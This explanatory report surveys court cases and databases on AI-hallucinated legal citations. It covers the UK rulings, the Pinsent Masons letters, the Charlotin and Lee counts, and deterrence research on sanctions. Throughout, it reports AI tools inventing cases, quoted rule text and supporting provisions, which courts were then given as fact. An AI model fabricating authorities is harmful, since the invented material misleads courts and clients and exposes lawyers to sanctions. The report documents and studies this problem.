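Tahir Mohammed of TMF Immigration Lawyers drafted the appellant's grounds of appeal. He cited *Horleston v SSHD* [2007] EWCA Civ 654, but that citation number belongs to an equal pay case about female support staff. When the tribunal demanded an explanation, he replied the same day that it was a human error and that he had "unequivocally" not used a chatbot. He later searched his browsing history, could not find where the case had come from, and accepted that AI might have invented it. His best guess was that he had clicked on "AI Mode" during a Google search without realizing it.

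The judges tried Google's AI themselves. As far as they could establish, no reported case called *Horleston* had ever existed, but the AI named the Court of Appeal judges who had supposedly decided it, then named different ones when the question was reworded slightly. Every judge it named had been sitting in that court at the time, so each answer looked plausible on its own. The test makes Mohammed's guess about where he got the case credible, but does not prove it. Other lawyers could use the same check, since details that change when the question is reworded probably do not come from a real judgment.

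Mohammed accepted that he should have checked the citation. The day before the hearing, he had reported himself to the Immigration Advice Authority, which regulates immigration advisers, and to the SRA, since he is also a solicitor. The judges said that they would otherwise have referred him to a regulator, and that *Ayinde* applies equally to immigration advisers.

He also told the judges that he had pasted emails to clients and Home Office decision letters into ChatGPT to improve or summarize them. They considered that this places the information "on the internet in the public domain", breaches client confidentiality and waives legal privilege, which protects communications between lawyers and clients from disclosure. They said that any such conduct should be reported to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, and might itself justify a referral to the SRA.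 They suggested closed tools such as Microsoft Copilot for summaries.

This describes the technology too broadly. A chatbot company receives the text a user enters but does not ordinarily publish it. The practical advice is still sound, because giving a client's papers to an outside company without permission can breach confidentiality. But the outcome of neither case depended on this point, and a later court may take a narrower view, especially of privilege.

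### The supervisor in Munir

The second case began when Fiza Munir, a Pakistani national who had come to Britain as a student, challenged a refusal to let her stay after her studies. In June 2025 her solicitors, City Law Practice, filed 20 pages of grounds. Judge Blundell could not find four of the authorities as cited. One had the name of a case he had decided, but the grounds named the wrong court and described a ruling he had not made.

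Zubair Rasheed, the solicitor named on the claim form, was also the firm's compliance officer. He said that a "part-time trainee lawyer", Waheed Malik, had drafted the grounds from an outdated template, blogs and personal notes. Rasheed blamed his failure to supervise on his mother's illness, but his medical evidence dated her hospital stay to August, after the filing.

His account became less convincing when the judges questioned him. Malik turned out to be his brother, whom Rasheed now described as a "very junior caseworker". Rasheed offered to show the judges a spreadsheet recording who had worked on each case, but Munir's case was not on it. He said that the firm would have deleted the entry in March 2025, three months before it filed her claim. He had also deleted the outdated template and could not say what kind of document it was. He gave several different answers when asked how many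 other cases his brother had worked on, and said, "Nothing is for sure."

The judges referred Rasheed to the SRA. They did not need to know exactly how the errors had arisen, because a qualified lawyer must check the document whether a "hapless trainee" or ChatGPT introduced them. They also held that a supervisor who lets a junior colleague's false citation through is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who misses one in his own work. Both fail the tribunal, the public and the client, but the supervisor also fails to help the junior colleague develop.

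That is a rather weak basis for a general ranking. A lawyer who consults a chatbot knows where the citation came from, while a supervisor may not. A stronger reason, suggested by the facts of *Munir*, is that one careless supervisor can let errors into many cases. The judges' word "likely" also allows an exception for a supervisor whom a junior colleague has deceived. The two dissenting justices in Georgia raised a similar concern, writing that a district attorney must be able to trust her assistants.

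Like Sarah Forey in *Ayinde*, Rasheed argued that real cases supported his points. The tribunal replied that the citation itself still matters, because a wrong one sends the judge on "a fool's errand". Blundell's order in the case named the council in *Ayinde* as Hackney instead of Haringey, but the slip was harmless because the citation number was right and a reader could still find the judgment. The numbers in Munir's grounds were wrong. The tribunal has since added a statement of truth about authorities to its claim form.

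### Two county court cases involving the same software

Many law firms manage their cases with LEAP, a program that can also suggest case law. Two county court judges dealt with false citations from firms that had used it and divided the responsibility differently.

The first case was a former student's claim against Birmingham City University for breach of contract, negligence and fraud, according to Legal Futures' *Law firm that cited fake AI-generated cases to pay wasted costs*. In July 2025 her solicitors, Gordon & Thompson, applied to amend the claim and cited two nonexistent cases about amendments. The citation given for *Qureshi v Qureshi* belongs to a case about compulsory purchase, and the number given for *Z Ltd v A Ltd* belongs to an asylum case.

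In *Ndaryiyumvire v Birmingham City University* (2025), in the County Court at Birmingham, the solicitor Raphael Newton explained how an application with his name printed on it came to be filed. By his account, a member of the administrative staff had drafted the application with LEAP, and someone on the staff had signed it above his name and filed it, thinking it was finished. Newton was ill and had not read it. When the university's solicitors asked for copies of the cases it cited, he did not answer directly. He filed a new application four days after the first and asked the court to disregard the old one.

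Newton said that more than 2,700 British law firms used LEAP, that he had attended training on it, and that nobody had told him it could invent cases. Judge Charman thought that using the program was probably reasonable but that filing its output unchecked was not. Newton also had not known about the *Ayinde* judgment, which was issued more than a month before the firm filed the application.

Charman made a wasted costs order against the firm, not Newton. In *Ayinde*, the High Court had described the misconduct as placing false material before a court, intending the court to treat it as genuine. That does not easily describe the mistaken filing of a draft by someone who believed the cases were real. Charman applied the description to the firm because solicitors answer for their staff's work, and he called the episode "in substance a failure of management". He did not separately refer Newton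 to the SRA because he understood that it is told of every wasted costs order. He had not yet set the amount. He also had a transcript of his ruling published so that there would be a record if the firm did anything similar again.

The second case, *Rodney v Gee’z Micro Bar & Pitstop* (County Court at Dudley, 2026), started as a small claim about the return of goods. Sabrena Rodney lost, and the firm AML Legal prepared her appeal. A paralegal used LEAP's research assistant and other electronic tools to summarize possible authorities. The summaries were meant to be working notes, but three pages of them went into the appeal bundle, the set of documents for the judge, under the heading "Authorities". They contained remarks that made sense only as advice to a lawyer, such as "your client was a litigant in person".

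The grounds of appeal and the written argument also had errors. Both cited *C v C* with the number of a family case about disclosure, each for a different point, and the case supported neither. The other side's barrister noticed the problems. Rodney's side then hired a barrister, who replaced the written argument and acknowledged the errors in the old one, but the summaries and the faulty grounds remained in the new bundle. The appeal still partly succeeded.

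Mahmood Hussain, who had qualified as a solicitor in 1995, took full responsibility. He had reviewed the paralegal's summaries without checking the cases. Judge Grimshaw accepted his explanation and believed his remorse was sincere. Hussain had completed an Open University course on generative AI four days before the hearing. He asked the judge not to refer him, saying that everyone had learned from what had happened.

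Grimshaw considered contempt before deciding on a referral. He found too little evidence that the solicitors had known the material was false, so the threshold for contempt was unlikely to be met. He also found that proceedings would be disproportionate in any case, because the solicitors had apologized, given a coherent explanation and tightened their procedures, the cases they cited all seemed to exist, and the main harm was wasted court time. He took into account that he was going to criticize them publicly and refer them to the SRA. Hussain's remorse counted against contempt proceedings, but Grimshaw still referred him.

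Grimshaw's wording leaves some doubt about how serious he thought the fault was. He attributed the errors to "a reckless disregard for ensuring accuracy", but also wrote that the solicitors had probably used the material negligently. The difference between recklessness and negligence can matter for contempt, because a lawyer who does not care whether a citation is real may have no honest belief that it is.

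He also referred Kossar Qureshi, the firm's director, who said she had not worked on the documents. Both solicitors claimed that a template had automatically added her name to the written argument. Grimshaw struggled to accept this, because the name was at the end, where an author would sign, and most of the firm's other documents did not have it.

The two rulings differ mostly because Hussain had read the material and signed one of the documents with a statement of truth, while Newton had done neither. Qureshi's referral rested instead on her position as director and the doubts about her name. County court decisions do not bind other judges, so similar cases may continue to end differently.

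### Two letters from Pinsent Masons

Pinsent Masons, a large international law firm, misled the High Court twice in about two weeks while testing an AI program. The firm was acting in a routine application to transfer an insolvency practitioner's cases to replacements because he was changing firms. Nobody opposes such applications, and a judge usually decides them without a hearing. The draft order also released the departing practitioner from liability. On 20 March 2026 Judge Mullen asked what power he had to grant that release in a liquidation.

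The firm's letter of 30 March quoted rule 12.37(5) of the insolvency rules as expressly giving him that power. The real rule 12.37(5) concerns who may apply, and Mullen could not find the quoted words anywhere in the rules. When he asked about this, the firm replied in a letter of 14 April that the words were a "summary conclusion" drawn from several provisions, not a quotation. In the High Court's *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026), Mullen called this explanation "impossible to accept" because the first letter had introduced the words with "which provides as follows".

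He ordered the firm to explain, and it produced 59 pages of conversations between the AI program and a junior solicitor, referred to in the judgment as Lawyer A. On 20 March, Lawyer A had asked the program for the exact wording of the rule. The program generated the invented text, along with advice to check the wording on the government's legislation website. Lawyer A emailed the text to Samantha Poulton, a senior associate, without saying that it came from AI.

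On 30 March Steven Cottee, the partner in charge, approved the draft letter as "good to go" without checking the rule. Poulton gave the letter only a cursory review because Cottee had already checked it. Lawyer A then asked the program where the quotation came from. The reply wrongly stated that Lawyer A had supplied the words, and again recommended checking them. Lawyer A removed the quotation marks, left the rest of the presentation unchanged, and sent the letter nine minutes after the program's last warning.

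The program also wrote most of the second letter. After Mullen's query, Lawyer A pasted in the real rule. The program correctly responded that the quoted words were not there and drafted an admission. Lawyer A asked it to remove the apology from a later draft and to add a reason for citing rule 12.37(5). Poulton, who believed Lawyer A had summarized real provisions, sent a message saying the reply should apologize and explain that the text was a conclusion "drawn from X Y and Z". Lawyer A copied her message into the program, which filled in provisions for X, Y and Z.

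Mullen publicly admonished the firm, as well as Cottee and Poulton. He accepted that neither of them had meant to mislead him, but either could have found the error by reading the rule. The firm's AI policy warned about fabricated output and required an appropriately qualified person to check client work. Poulton nevertheless said she had not known about hallucinations. Both supervisors said they had not known Lawyer A was using AI on this case.

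Lawyer A's conduct troubled Mullen most. He considered whether the conversations about the second letter showed Lawyer A trying to invent a cover story, which could have been contempt. But Lawyer A had told the program "we dont want to mislead" and seemed to have copied Poulton's messages without thinking, so the explanation might have been carelessness. Mullen decided that taking the question further would be disproportionate, given the limited harm, Lawyer A's inexperience and the SRA's ability to investigate all three solicitors.

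Mullen did not name Lawyer A, who had not given evidence and would have needed a chance to respond first. He therefore criticized only the two supervisors by name, although Lawyer A was the one who had used the AI. This fits the emphasis on supervision in *Munir*, but Mullen left Lawyer A unnamed to save court time, and he did not find the supervisors more to blame.

He also said that if the firm had given the true reason after his first challenge and apologized, he might have only required it to cover its clients' costs. A false explanation was more dangerous than usual because nobody was opposing the application, so no other lawyer had a reason to test it.

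### When a lawyer has already reported the mistake

All these courts agreed that lawyers must check their citations and answer for work they delegate. Illness, time pressure, a junior colleague's research and trust in well-known software did not excuse anyone from that duty. The courts differed on whether to refer a lawyer who had already gone to the regulator.

| Lawyer | Report to a regulator before the ruling | Court's decision |
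|---|---|---|
| Abid Hussain, *Al-Haroun* | Reported himself | Referred him anyway |
| Tahir Mohammed, *UK* | Reported himself | No referral |
| Zubair Rasheed, *Munir* | None mentioned | Referred him |
| Raphael Newton, *Ndaryiyumvire* | None mentioned | No separate referral |
| Mahmood Hussain and Kossar Qureshi, *Rodney* | None mentioned | Referred both |
| Steven Cottee, Samantha Poulton and Lawyer A, *Cork* | The firm reported itself, and Lawyer A later came forward to the SRA | No referral, but the firm had to send the SRA the judgment |

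A court that refers a lawyer to the regulator can pass on its own evidence and doubts, but a lawyer who self-reports chooses what to disclose. In *Cork*, Mullen avoided much of this problem by giving the firm two working days to send the SRA his judgment, which lists questions about Lawyer A's honesty that he thought the SRA should explore. The Upper Tribunal, by contrast, relied on Mohammed to keep his promise to tell his regulators about the client documents he had put into ChatGPT.

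### Litigants and the lawyers who help them unseen

Self-represented litigants account for 64% of the entries in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, a collection of suspected and confirmed cases kept by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026). They have no professional regulator, but a court can order them to pay costs. In the High Court's *Taiwo v Homelets of Bath Limited* (2025), Wemimo Mercy Taiwo wanted to appeal after a judge found her fundamentally dishonest and therefore dismissed her claim for about £2 million over an attempted eviction.

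A written argument filed in her name in March 2025 cited *Irani v Duchy Farm Kennels* [2020] EWCA Civ 405. Mr Justice Constable asked for a copy of the case but never received one. He concluded that it was bogus and that AI had no doubt created it. Her cousin Emmanuel Diamond, who had been conducting the litigation for her, said that he had stepped back at the time and that various people had helped her write the document. Constable rejected this as "wholly untrue" and found that Diamond had been in control throughout. Another document, signed by Diamond himself, cited a non-existent Court of Appeal decision that Google's AI Overview could reproduce.

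On 3 December 2025 Constable refused permission to appeal and ordered Taiwo to pay 75% of the company's costs since March, with £7,500 due as a first installment. He also barred her and Diamond from making further applications in the case without permission. He based the costs order on hopeless arguments and repeated new versions of the same documents as well as the false citations, so it is impossible to say how much of the bill the citations account for. The order was against Taiwo, but an earlier order had already let the company collect the costs she owed from Diamond.

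Constable considered false citations just as unsatisfactory when they come from someone without a lawyer, although the sanction may be different. He also warned that lawyers who write or review documents for such litigants without being named may face a misconduct referral or contempt proceedings if a court identifies them, even if they worked for free. In this case, the file properties of a later document led the company's solicitors to a law firm, and Diamond then confirmed that Taiwo had hired it to help with that document. Constable did not find that the firm was responsible for the false citations.

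### Later cases and disciplinary results

Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) summarizes two more High Court disputes that the Guardian described in November 2026. In one, between two Nigerian oil companies over $21 million, a barrister relied on a ruling that AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. The judge hearing the case warned of the dangers of using AI output "without verification". The other dispute was between tax lawyers and involved references to non-existent cases. The judge called the use of AI hallucinations "unacceptable".

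The clearest disciplinary result is still the case of Abhishek Kumar, a registered foreign lawyer whom the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal struck off. He argued that *Ayinde* did not directly apply to him because he was not a solicitor, but the tribunal held that he had to meet his profession's standards. When the SRA's barrister questioned the citations in his defense, he used AI to draft his reply, which contained more false material. The tribunal gave "very substantial weight" to that second use, Legal Futures reports. The tribunal also said that citing a non-existent case may differ from giving an incorrect citation in how much harm it causes and how much the lawyer is to blame. Hussain and Qureshi might rely on that remark, since the cases in *Rodney* were real.

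The SRA was making enquiries about the three Pinsent Masons solicitors in May 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Pinsents' botched AI use sparks dependency alarm* (2026). No outcome has become public. The decision on Kumar suggests that the letter of 14 April, in which the firm used AI to explain an AI error, could count against them more than the original false quotation.

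## How many cases there are and what the counts show

By late November 2026, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, had collected 2,334 decisions on filings that contained AI-hallucinated material. Most published statistics on the problem come from his database, although Britain has two counts of its own.

### How Charlotin builds his database

Charlotin started the database in April 2025 after noticing how little data existed on hallucinations in legal work, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He finds decisions through referrals and targeted searches and uses software to extract and label their details. Each entry lists the court, the date, who filed the material, the AI tool if known, the kind of error and the outcome.

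Charlotin requires a finding, explicit or implied, that someone relied on hallucinated material, and more than a passing reference to AI. An opponent's accusation is normally not enough, but he includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged and never confirmed, which he calls "a judgment call on my part". *Warfield v. W.N. Morehouse Truck Line*, a Tennessee case, is probably one of these exceptions. The trucking company complained that Warfield had cited non-existent cases. The court noted the complaint, imposed no sanction and dismissed the case because it lacked jurisdiction over the company.

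The rule excludes false citations unrelated to AI, but it leaves some room for interpretation. In *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026), Jukka Ruohonen of the University of Southern Denmark warns that Charlotin has not published details of how he collects the data. Charlotin also offers a citation checker that he developed from the database, which gives him a commercial reason to call the problem serious. But he told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

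### Growth in 2025 and a possible decline in 2026

The totals below come, in order, from Willison (2025), Bloomberg Government, Charlotin's own page, *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), Vaquill AI and Robert. The monthly averages are rounded to the nearest ten.

| Date | Decisions in the database | Average added per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | |
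| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 80 |
| Late April 2026 | 1,352 | 160 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 160 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 150 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 100 |

These averages measure how fast Charlotin adds decisions, not how fast courts issue them. Of the 2,203 entries that Demir found on 19 October 2026, 1,264 were from 2026 and 939 were from earlier years. The database held 712 entries at the end of December 2025, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 older decisions during 2026.

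Sorting the decisions by date shows the trend more clearly. Robert reports 462 decisions for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. On these figures, the first quarter was the peak, although Charlotin told NPR in April that the rate was still increasing.

The third-quarter count is 19% below the first-quarter count. The gap will probably narrow, because Charlotin will find more decisions from recent months than from early in the year. He would need 86 more from the third quarter to match the first, which is possible given how many older decisions he has added before. The fourth-quarter figure covers less than eight weeks and is even less complete. The steep growth of 2025 seems to have stopped, but 2026 already has more decisions than all earlier years combined.

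Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. This fits the 2026 tests, in which the best models rarely invented an authority but more often misattributed real ones. Those errors are harder to notice, so part of the decline could be due to courts missing them.

The counts also somewhat exaggerate the growth before 2026. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, counts 11 American entries from 2023, 37 from 2024 and 524 from 2025. Charlotin began collecting decisions in April 2025 and had to go back for earlier ones, so he probably missed more of those. These omissions are unlikely to explain most of the fourteenfold increase from 2024 to 2025.

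### Where the cases come from and who files them

On 10 October 2026 the United States had 1,492 of the 2,184 entries, or 68%, about the same share as in April. Charlotin told Robert that his American coverage is particularly strong because court information is more accessible in the United States, so the share is poor evidence that Americans are more careless than others. Law360 Canada's *Prevalence of AI hallucinations in the legal context* (2025) listed 123 cases in the United States, 17 in Australia, 13 in Canada and nine in the UK.

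Vaquill AI downloaded the data in October 2026 and found that self-represented litigants accounted for 885 of the American entries (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). Most of the others involved judges, prosecutors or expert witnesses. By its count, American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

Vaquill AI sells legal data, so its figures are worth checking against other counts. Langham, using the same database in July, counted 208 lawyers for 2025, one more than the vendor. She did not separate lawyers from other filers in 2024, but her total of 37 for that year is consistent with the vendor's count of 14 lawyers. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit cited 239 American cases involving lawyers, which is also consistent with the vendor's figures. The vendor's method was slightly broad because it counted every entry whose filer field contained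 the word "lawyer", including government lawyers and entries that named a lawyer alongside someone else. The agreement confirms the vendor's arithmetic but not the database's completeness, because all three counts rely on that database.

Langham's count of lawyers for 2026 rose from 256 on 27 July to 361 by October. That is just over 40 a month, compared with about 37 a month earlier in the year. The worldwide decline had therefore not clearly extended to American lawyers by then, although some of the later additions were probably older decisions.

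Self-represented litigants appear in Charlotin's database far more often than their share of lawsuits would suggest. *Pro Se Automation*, a study of about 4.6 million federal civil cases not brought by prisoners, found that people without lawyers filed 16.8% of such cases in the 2025 fiscal year, up from a long-term level of about 11%. The comparison is rough because the database also includes state courts, prisoners' cases and self-represented defendants, but the gap is large. A plausible reason is that people without lawyers rarely have a paid legal database or a colleague to check the draft.

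### Kinds of error

According to Demir, 933 of the 2,203 entries, or 42%, involved a real authority cited for something it does not support. Many of these also contained fabricated citations, because one filing can have several kinds of error.

The categories overlap in Charlotin's database. In a run of 50 entries, for decisions dated 4 to 17 November 2025, 21 (42%) involved misattribution or other misrepresentation, and 48 involved something invented or allegedly invented, such as a case, a quotation or an exhibit. The other two recorded only misattribution.

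Tests of language models found the reverse. Courts may notice misattribution mainly when a fabricated case has already made them suspicious. They may also be slower to blame AI for a misdescribed case, since lawyers misdescribed cases before ChatGPT too. Either way, the database probably misses a larger share of misattributed citations than of fabricated ones.

### What happened to the people who filed them

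Of the same 50 entries, 21 list no outcome and 11 list only a warning. Only four list a sum of money, and one of those sums is $1, apparently a placeholder for an amount not yet set. In the more unusual of the remaining cases, a German court cut an expert witness's fee to zero, a court in Qatar held a lawyer in contempt, and Colombia's supreme court quashed an order in which a judge had used two false quotations.

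Penalties are more common in larger samples, especially for lawyers:

| American entries | With a monetary penalty | With a disciplinary referral or professional sanction |
|---|---|---|
| All filers, 2025 (Langham) | 97 of 524 (19%) | 59 (11%) |
| All filers, 2026 to 27 July (Langham) | 58 of 668 (9%) | 21 (3%) |
| Lawyers only, all years to October 2026 (Vaquill AI) | 158 of 587 (27%) | 116 (20%) |

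The median recorded sum for lawyers is $3,000, the same as each of Judge Wang's first fines in the Lindell case. The sum was $5,000 or more in 69 entries. The database combines fines with fee awards, so it can't show how much of the money was meant as punishment. For example, it lists $28,000 for *Lewis v. Eagle County Government*, a Colorado case in which the court imposed a $3,000 fine and later added $25,000 in costs.

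Ruohonen's worldwide figures are similar. He searched the text of 719 entries for keywords and found warnings in about 28% and fines in about 19%. Most of the American fines were below $5,000.

The largest awards grew in the first seven months of 2026, but by Langham's count the share of American decisions with any monetary penalty was less than half that of 2025. Part of the drop is probably temporary. Four of the 50 entries from November 2025 were still at the order-to-show-cause stage, and many of the 2026 cases that Langham counted in July may also have been waiting for a decision on sanctions. Judges may also now be giving warnings in routine cases and saving large penalties for lawyers who lie about what happened.

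The outcome column can also overstate how often courts punish fabricated citations. The entry for *Grimmer v. Citibank* records that a Minnesota court permanently dismissed the complaint of a self-represented litigant who had cited non-existent cases. But the court had declined to pursue Rule 11 sanctions, partly because he had apologized, so the dismissal should not be counted as a punishment for the citations.

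### The British counts

The barrister Matthew Lee has kept a tracker of British cases since early 2025, when he knew of only two or three. It had 76 entries on 3 September 2026, according to Lee's *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026), and reached 100 on 28 October. It grew by an average of 13 entries a month between those dates, though some of the new entries may concern older decisions. Lee had expected better technology to reduce the problem by now and wrote that he "was proved wrong". His tracker shows no decline like the one in Charlotin's worldwide figures.

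The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026. Lee added almost that many entries in eight weeks.

The two counts measure different things. Lee's count of 100 covers the whole UK, including Scottish courts, and goes back to before 2026. It includes suspected and disputed errors, and Lee warns that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI or behaved improperly. He also counts research entries, which do not always correspond to separate judgments. His total is therefore too high as a count of confirmed AI errors by British litigants and lawyers. The Bureau's count of at least 25 covers only one year and a smaller area, so it is too low as an estimate of how many filings contained such errors.

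Self-represented litigants account for 64% of Lee's entries, and he provisionally attributes another 18% to lawyers or law firms. The remaining 18% are mixed, unclear or involve someone else. The lawyers' share is less than half the American figure of 39%, but this does not show that British lawyers are more careful. Lee counts lawyers who represent themselves as self-represented, and 45% of his entries come from employment tribunals and the First-tier Tribunal, where many people appear without a lawyer.

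### What no count can show

All these counts include only cases where someone noticed the error and a court wrote about it. If Torres had not appealed the order in the California dispute over a pet dog, the fake cases it cited would probably never have entered any database. Nobody knows how many other orders citing fake cases are still in force.

Errors that people do notice can also go unrecorded. The parties may settle before a ruling, or a lawyer may withdraw the filing during Rule 11's 21-day grace period. Charlotin's rule can exclude even a famous incident, such as Sullivan & Cromwell's, if the judge does not mention AI. In England, the Solicitors Regulation Authority received 42 reports of possible AI misuse in a year, more than twice the number of entries involving lawyers in Lee's whole tracker. Some of those reports may not have concerned citations, but the difference suggests that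 published rulings capture only part of the problem.

Changes in judges' behavior also affect the trend. A judge who has read about *Mata* is more likely to look up an unfamiliar case, so the count could have risen in 2025 even if the number of false citations had stayed the same. Judges could now be getting used to fake cases and ignoring them, which would lower the count because they would write fewer decisions about them.

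Cases are also hard to count when lawyers deny using AI. Charlotin labels the tool "Implied" in 321 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers and "Unidentified" in another 145. Some of those errors may have been human. A court may also accept a lawyer's claim that an AI error was a typing mistake, keeping the case out of the database. The missing information also weakens claims about which tools produced the errors. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported that chatbots were the most common source, but Vaquill AI found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 entries. About half of those mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers.

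The largest gap in the data is that nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings contained no false citations, so nobody can calculate how often lawyers who use AI get into trouble. *Pro Se Automation* covers more than 200,000 new federal cases a year, so the 524 American decisions from 2025 amount to about one for every 400 cases. The true proportion of lawsuits is much lower, because the 524 include state court decisions, and state courts handle nearly all American cases. This low proportion supports Charlotin's view that the known cases are few, but most of those lawsuits may have involved no AI.

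The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* reports that one in five complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, contained AI-generated text in a federal study. A Stanford team examined complaints in four state courts, using filings from Charlotin's database as known examples of AI writing. In Santa Clara County, California, it found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints it examined from 2026, up from almost none in 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports a similar share for San Francisco and notes that both figures exclude debt collection cases.

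Such estimates are still uncertain. One detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints as AI-written, depending on its settings. The Stanford researchers made their method conservative but calibrated it on filings that had gone wrong, and careful AI-assisted writing may look different. Complaints also usually cite fewer cases than briefs, so even a perfect count of AI-written complaints would not show how many lawyers used AI for a brief and got every citation right.

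## Why sanctions have not stopped the filings

Judges who raise the penalty for false citations usually say they want to deter other lawyers. Whether this works depends on why lawyers file unchecked citations. A lawyer who gambles on not getting caught may respond to a bigger fine, but one who never thought about the risk probably won't.

### How punishment deters

According to deterrence theory, which goes back to the Enlightenment thinkers Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham, people choose whether to commit an offense by weighing the gain against the expected punishment. Their choice depends on how likely the punishment is (certainty), how heavy it is (severity) and how soon it comes (speed).

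In *Deterrence*, a review of research on crime, Nagin concludes that the chance of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. One study he finds convincing compared Californians who faced a sentence of 25 years or more for their next serious offense with similar people who did not. Arrest rates were about 20% lower in the first group. Two others found no convincing effect when young people became old enough to face the heavier penalties of adult courts. Adding to an already heavy sentence seems to achieve little. However, in an experiment with people who owed court fines, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail strongly motivated them to pay.

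Getting caught also has informal consequences, such as lost social and economic standing, which Nagin notes may far exceed the official penalty. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) says harsher penalties do little to deter crime, partly because offenders know little about them. Sources agree less about how much the speed of punishment matters. The research company NSI (2024) ranks it second, after certainty, while Nagin says it is hard to measure and that its effect is unclear even in theory.

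This research mostly concerns crime and prison. Lawyers should be easier to deter than most people, because they have a license and a reputation to lose and they read court decisions as part of their work. But few of them intend to cite a fake case.

### HoosierVac and the judges' case for heavier penalties

In October 2024 Rafael Ramirez, a lawyer for the company HoosierVac in a federal lawsuit in Indiana, filed a brief citing a case that Magistrate Judge Mark Dinsmore could not find. Two of Ramirez's earlier briefs had the same problem. He admitted using generative AI, but said he had not known it could invent cases and had not checked the cases because the excerpts looked credible.

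In his report of 21 February 2025 to the US District Court for the Southern District of Indiana, Dinsmore listed three earlier penalties of $2,000 to $5,000 and wrote that they had "evidently failed to act as a deterrent". He treated Ramirez's ignorance as "evidence that those lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". He recommended a penalty of $15,000 ($5,000 for each brief).

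That inference is weak. Only the *Mata* fine had been public for long when Ramirez filed his last brief. A California court imposed the second penalty just a month before that brief, and a Texas court imposed the third on 25 November 2024, almost four weeks after it. A lawyer who has never heard of a fine also cannot respond to its size. Ramirez's ignorance suggests that the news had not reached him, and a larger fine would help only if it got more attention.

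The US District Court for the Southern District of Indiana's *Order on Report and Recommendation* (28 May 2025) reduced the sanction to $6,000. Ramirez had argued that the damage to his reputation made any sanction moot. The district judge rejected this but took the damage into account, along with Ramirez's efforts to educate himself about AI. The judge also repeated Dinsmore's statement that earlier penalties had failed to deter, yet the reduced sanction works out to $2,000 for each of the three briefs, the same as the smallest of those penalties.

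Two months later, Judge Anna Manasco went further in *Johnson v. Dunn*, in which three lawyers from the firm Butler Snow had filed two motions containing five citations invented by ChatGPT. She removed the lawyers from the case, reprimanded them and reported them to the licensing authorities. She wrote that fabricating legal authority "demands substantially greater accountability than the reprimands and modest fines" of earlier cases, as the ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers* reports. If fines and public embarrassment worked, she reasoned, "there would not be so many cases to cite". Unlike the judge in Indiana, she gave the lawyers no credit for embarrassment in the press, because she did not think courts should leave professional discipline to the media.

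Other judges have since reasoned similarly. The Sixth Circuit fined each lawyer in *Whiting* $15,000, calling smaller fines inadequate. A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from a case because three filings contained fictitious citations, and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

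### Small, rare and slow penalties

The complaint that penalties are too small fits most of the record. Of the 97 American monetary sanctions that Langham counted for 2025, 37 were between $1,000 and $5,000, ten were below $100, and only four were above $50,000. In the first seven months of 2026, two of 58 were above $50,000. In each year, more than four in five decisions involved no monetary sanction.

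Sanction amounts are also hard to predict. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* puts American sanctions at $5,000 in January 2026, $250 in February and at least $145,000 for the quarter, nearly all of it from March. The tally is incomplete, since the Fifth Circuit alone imposed $2,500 in February, but a few very large penalties did make up most of the quarter's total.

Nobody knows how likely a false citation is to be noticed, but judges have limited time to look. Bloomberg Government reports that one federal judge in Laredo, Texas, wrote that her court had "scant resources to spare" for finding them. Punishing lawyers for false citations also takes time. Magistrate Judge Lee Dunst in New York complained that five fake cases had forced him to survey decisions on attorney misconduct instead of "resolving a routine matter of civil procedure". A busy judge therefore has a reason to issue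 only a warning.

The software vendor Clio estimates in *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* that there has been one documented hallucination for every 41,000 American cases filed since the start of 2023. That rate could reassure some lawyers, but most of those cases may have involved no AI.

Punishment is also slow. Ramirez received a final sanction seven months after his last brief, and the English lawyers in *Ayinde* had no public disciplinary outcome almost 18 months after the judgment. Courts have so far made the worst penalties heavier without making punishment noticeably faster or more certain. If Nagin's findings apply to lawyers, heavier penalties should have only a modest effect.

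### What lawyers know about the risk

Ignorance that AI can be wrong doesn't explain *Johnson v. Dunn*, though it was a plausible explanation for filings in 2023 and may still have applied to Ramirez in 2024. Butler Snow had emailed all its lawyers in June 2023 to warn that AI output could look perfectly researched but be "wholly inaccurate", and its policy required them to check any results through traditional research. The lawyer who used ChatGPT admitted breaking the policy.

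In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. He still filed a brief with quotations that did not exist, and the court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally.

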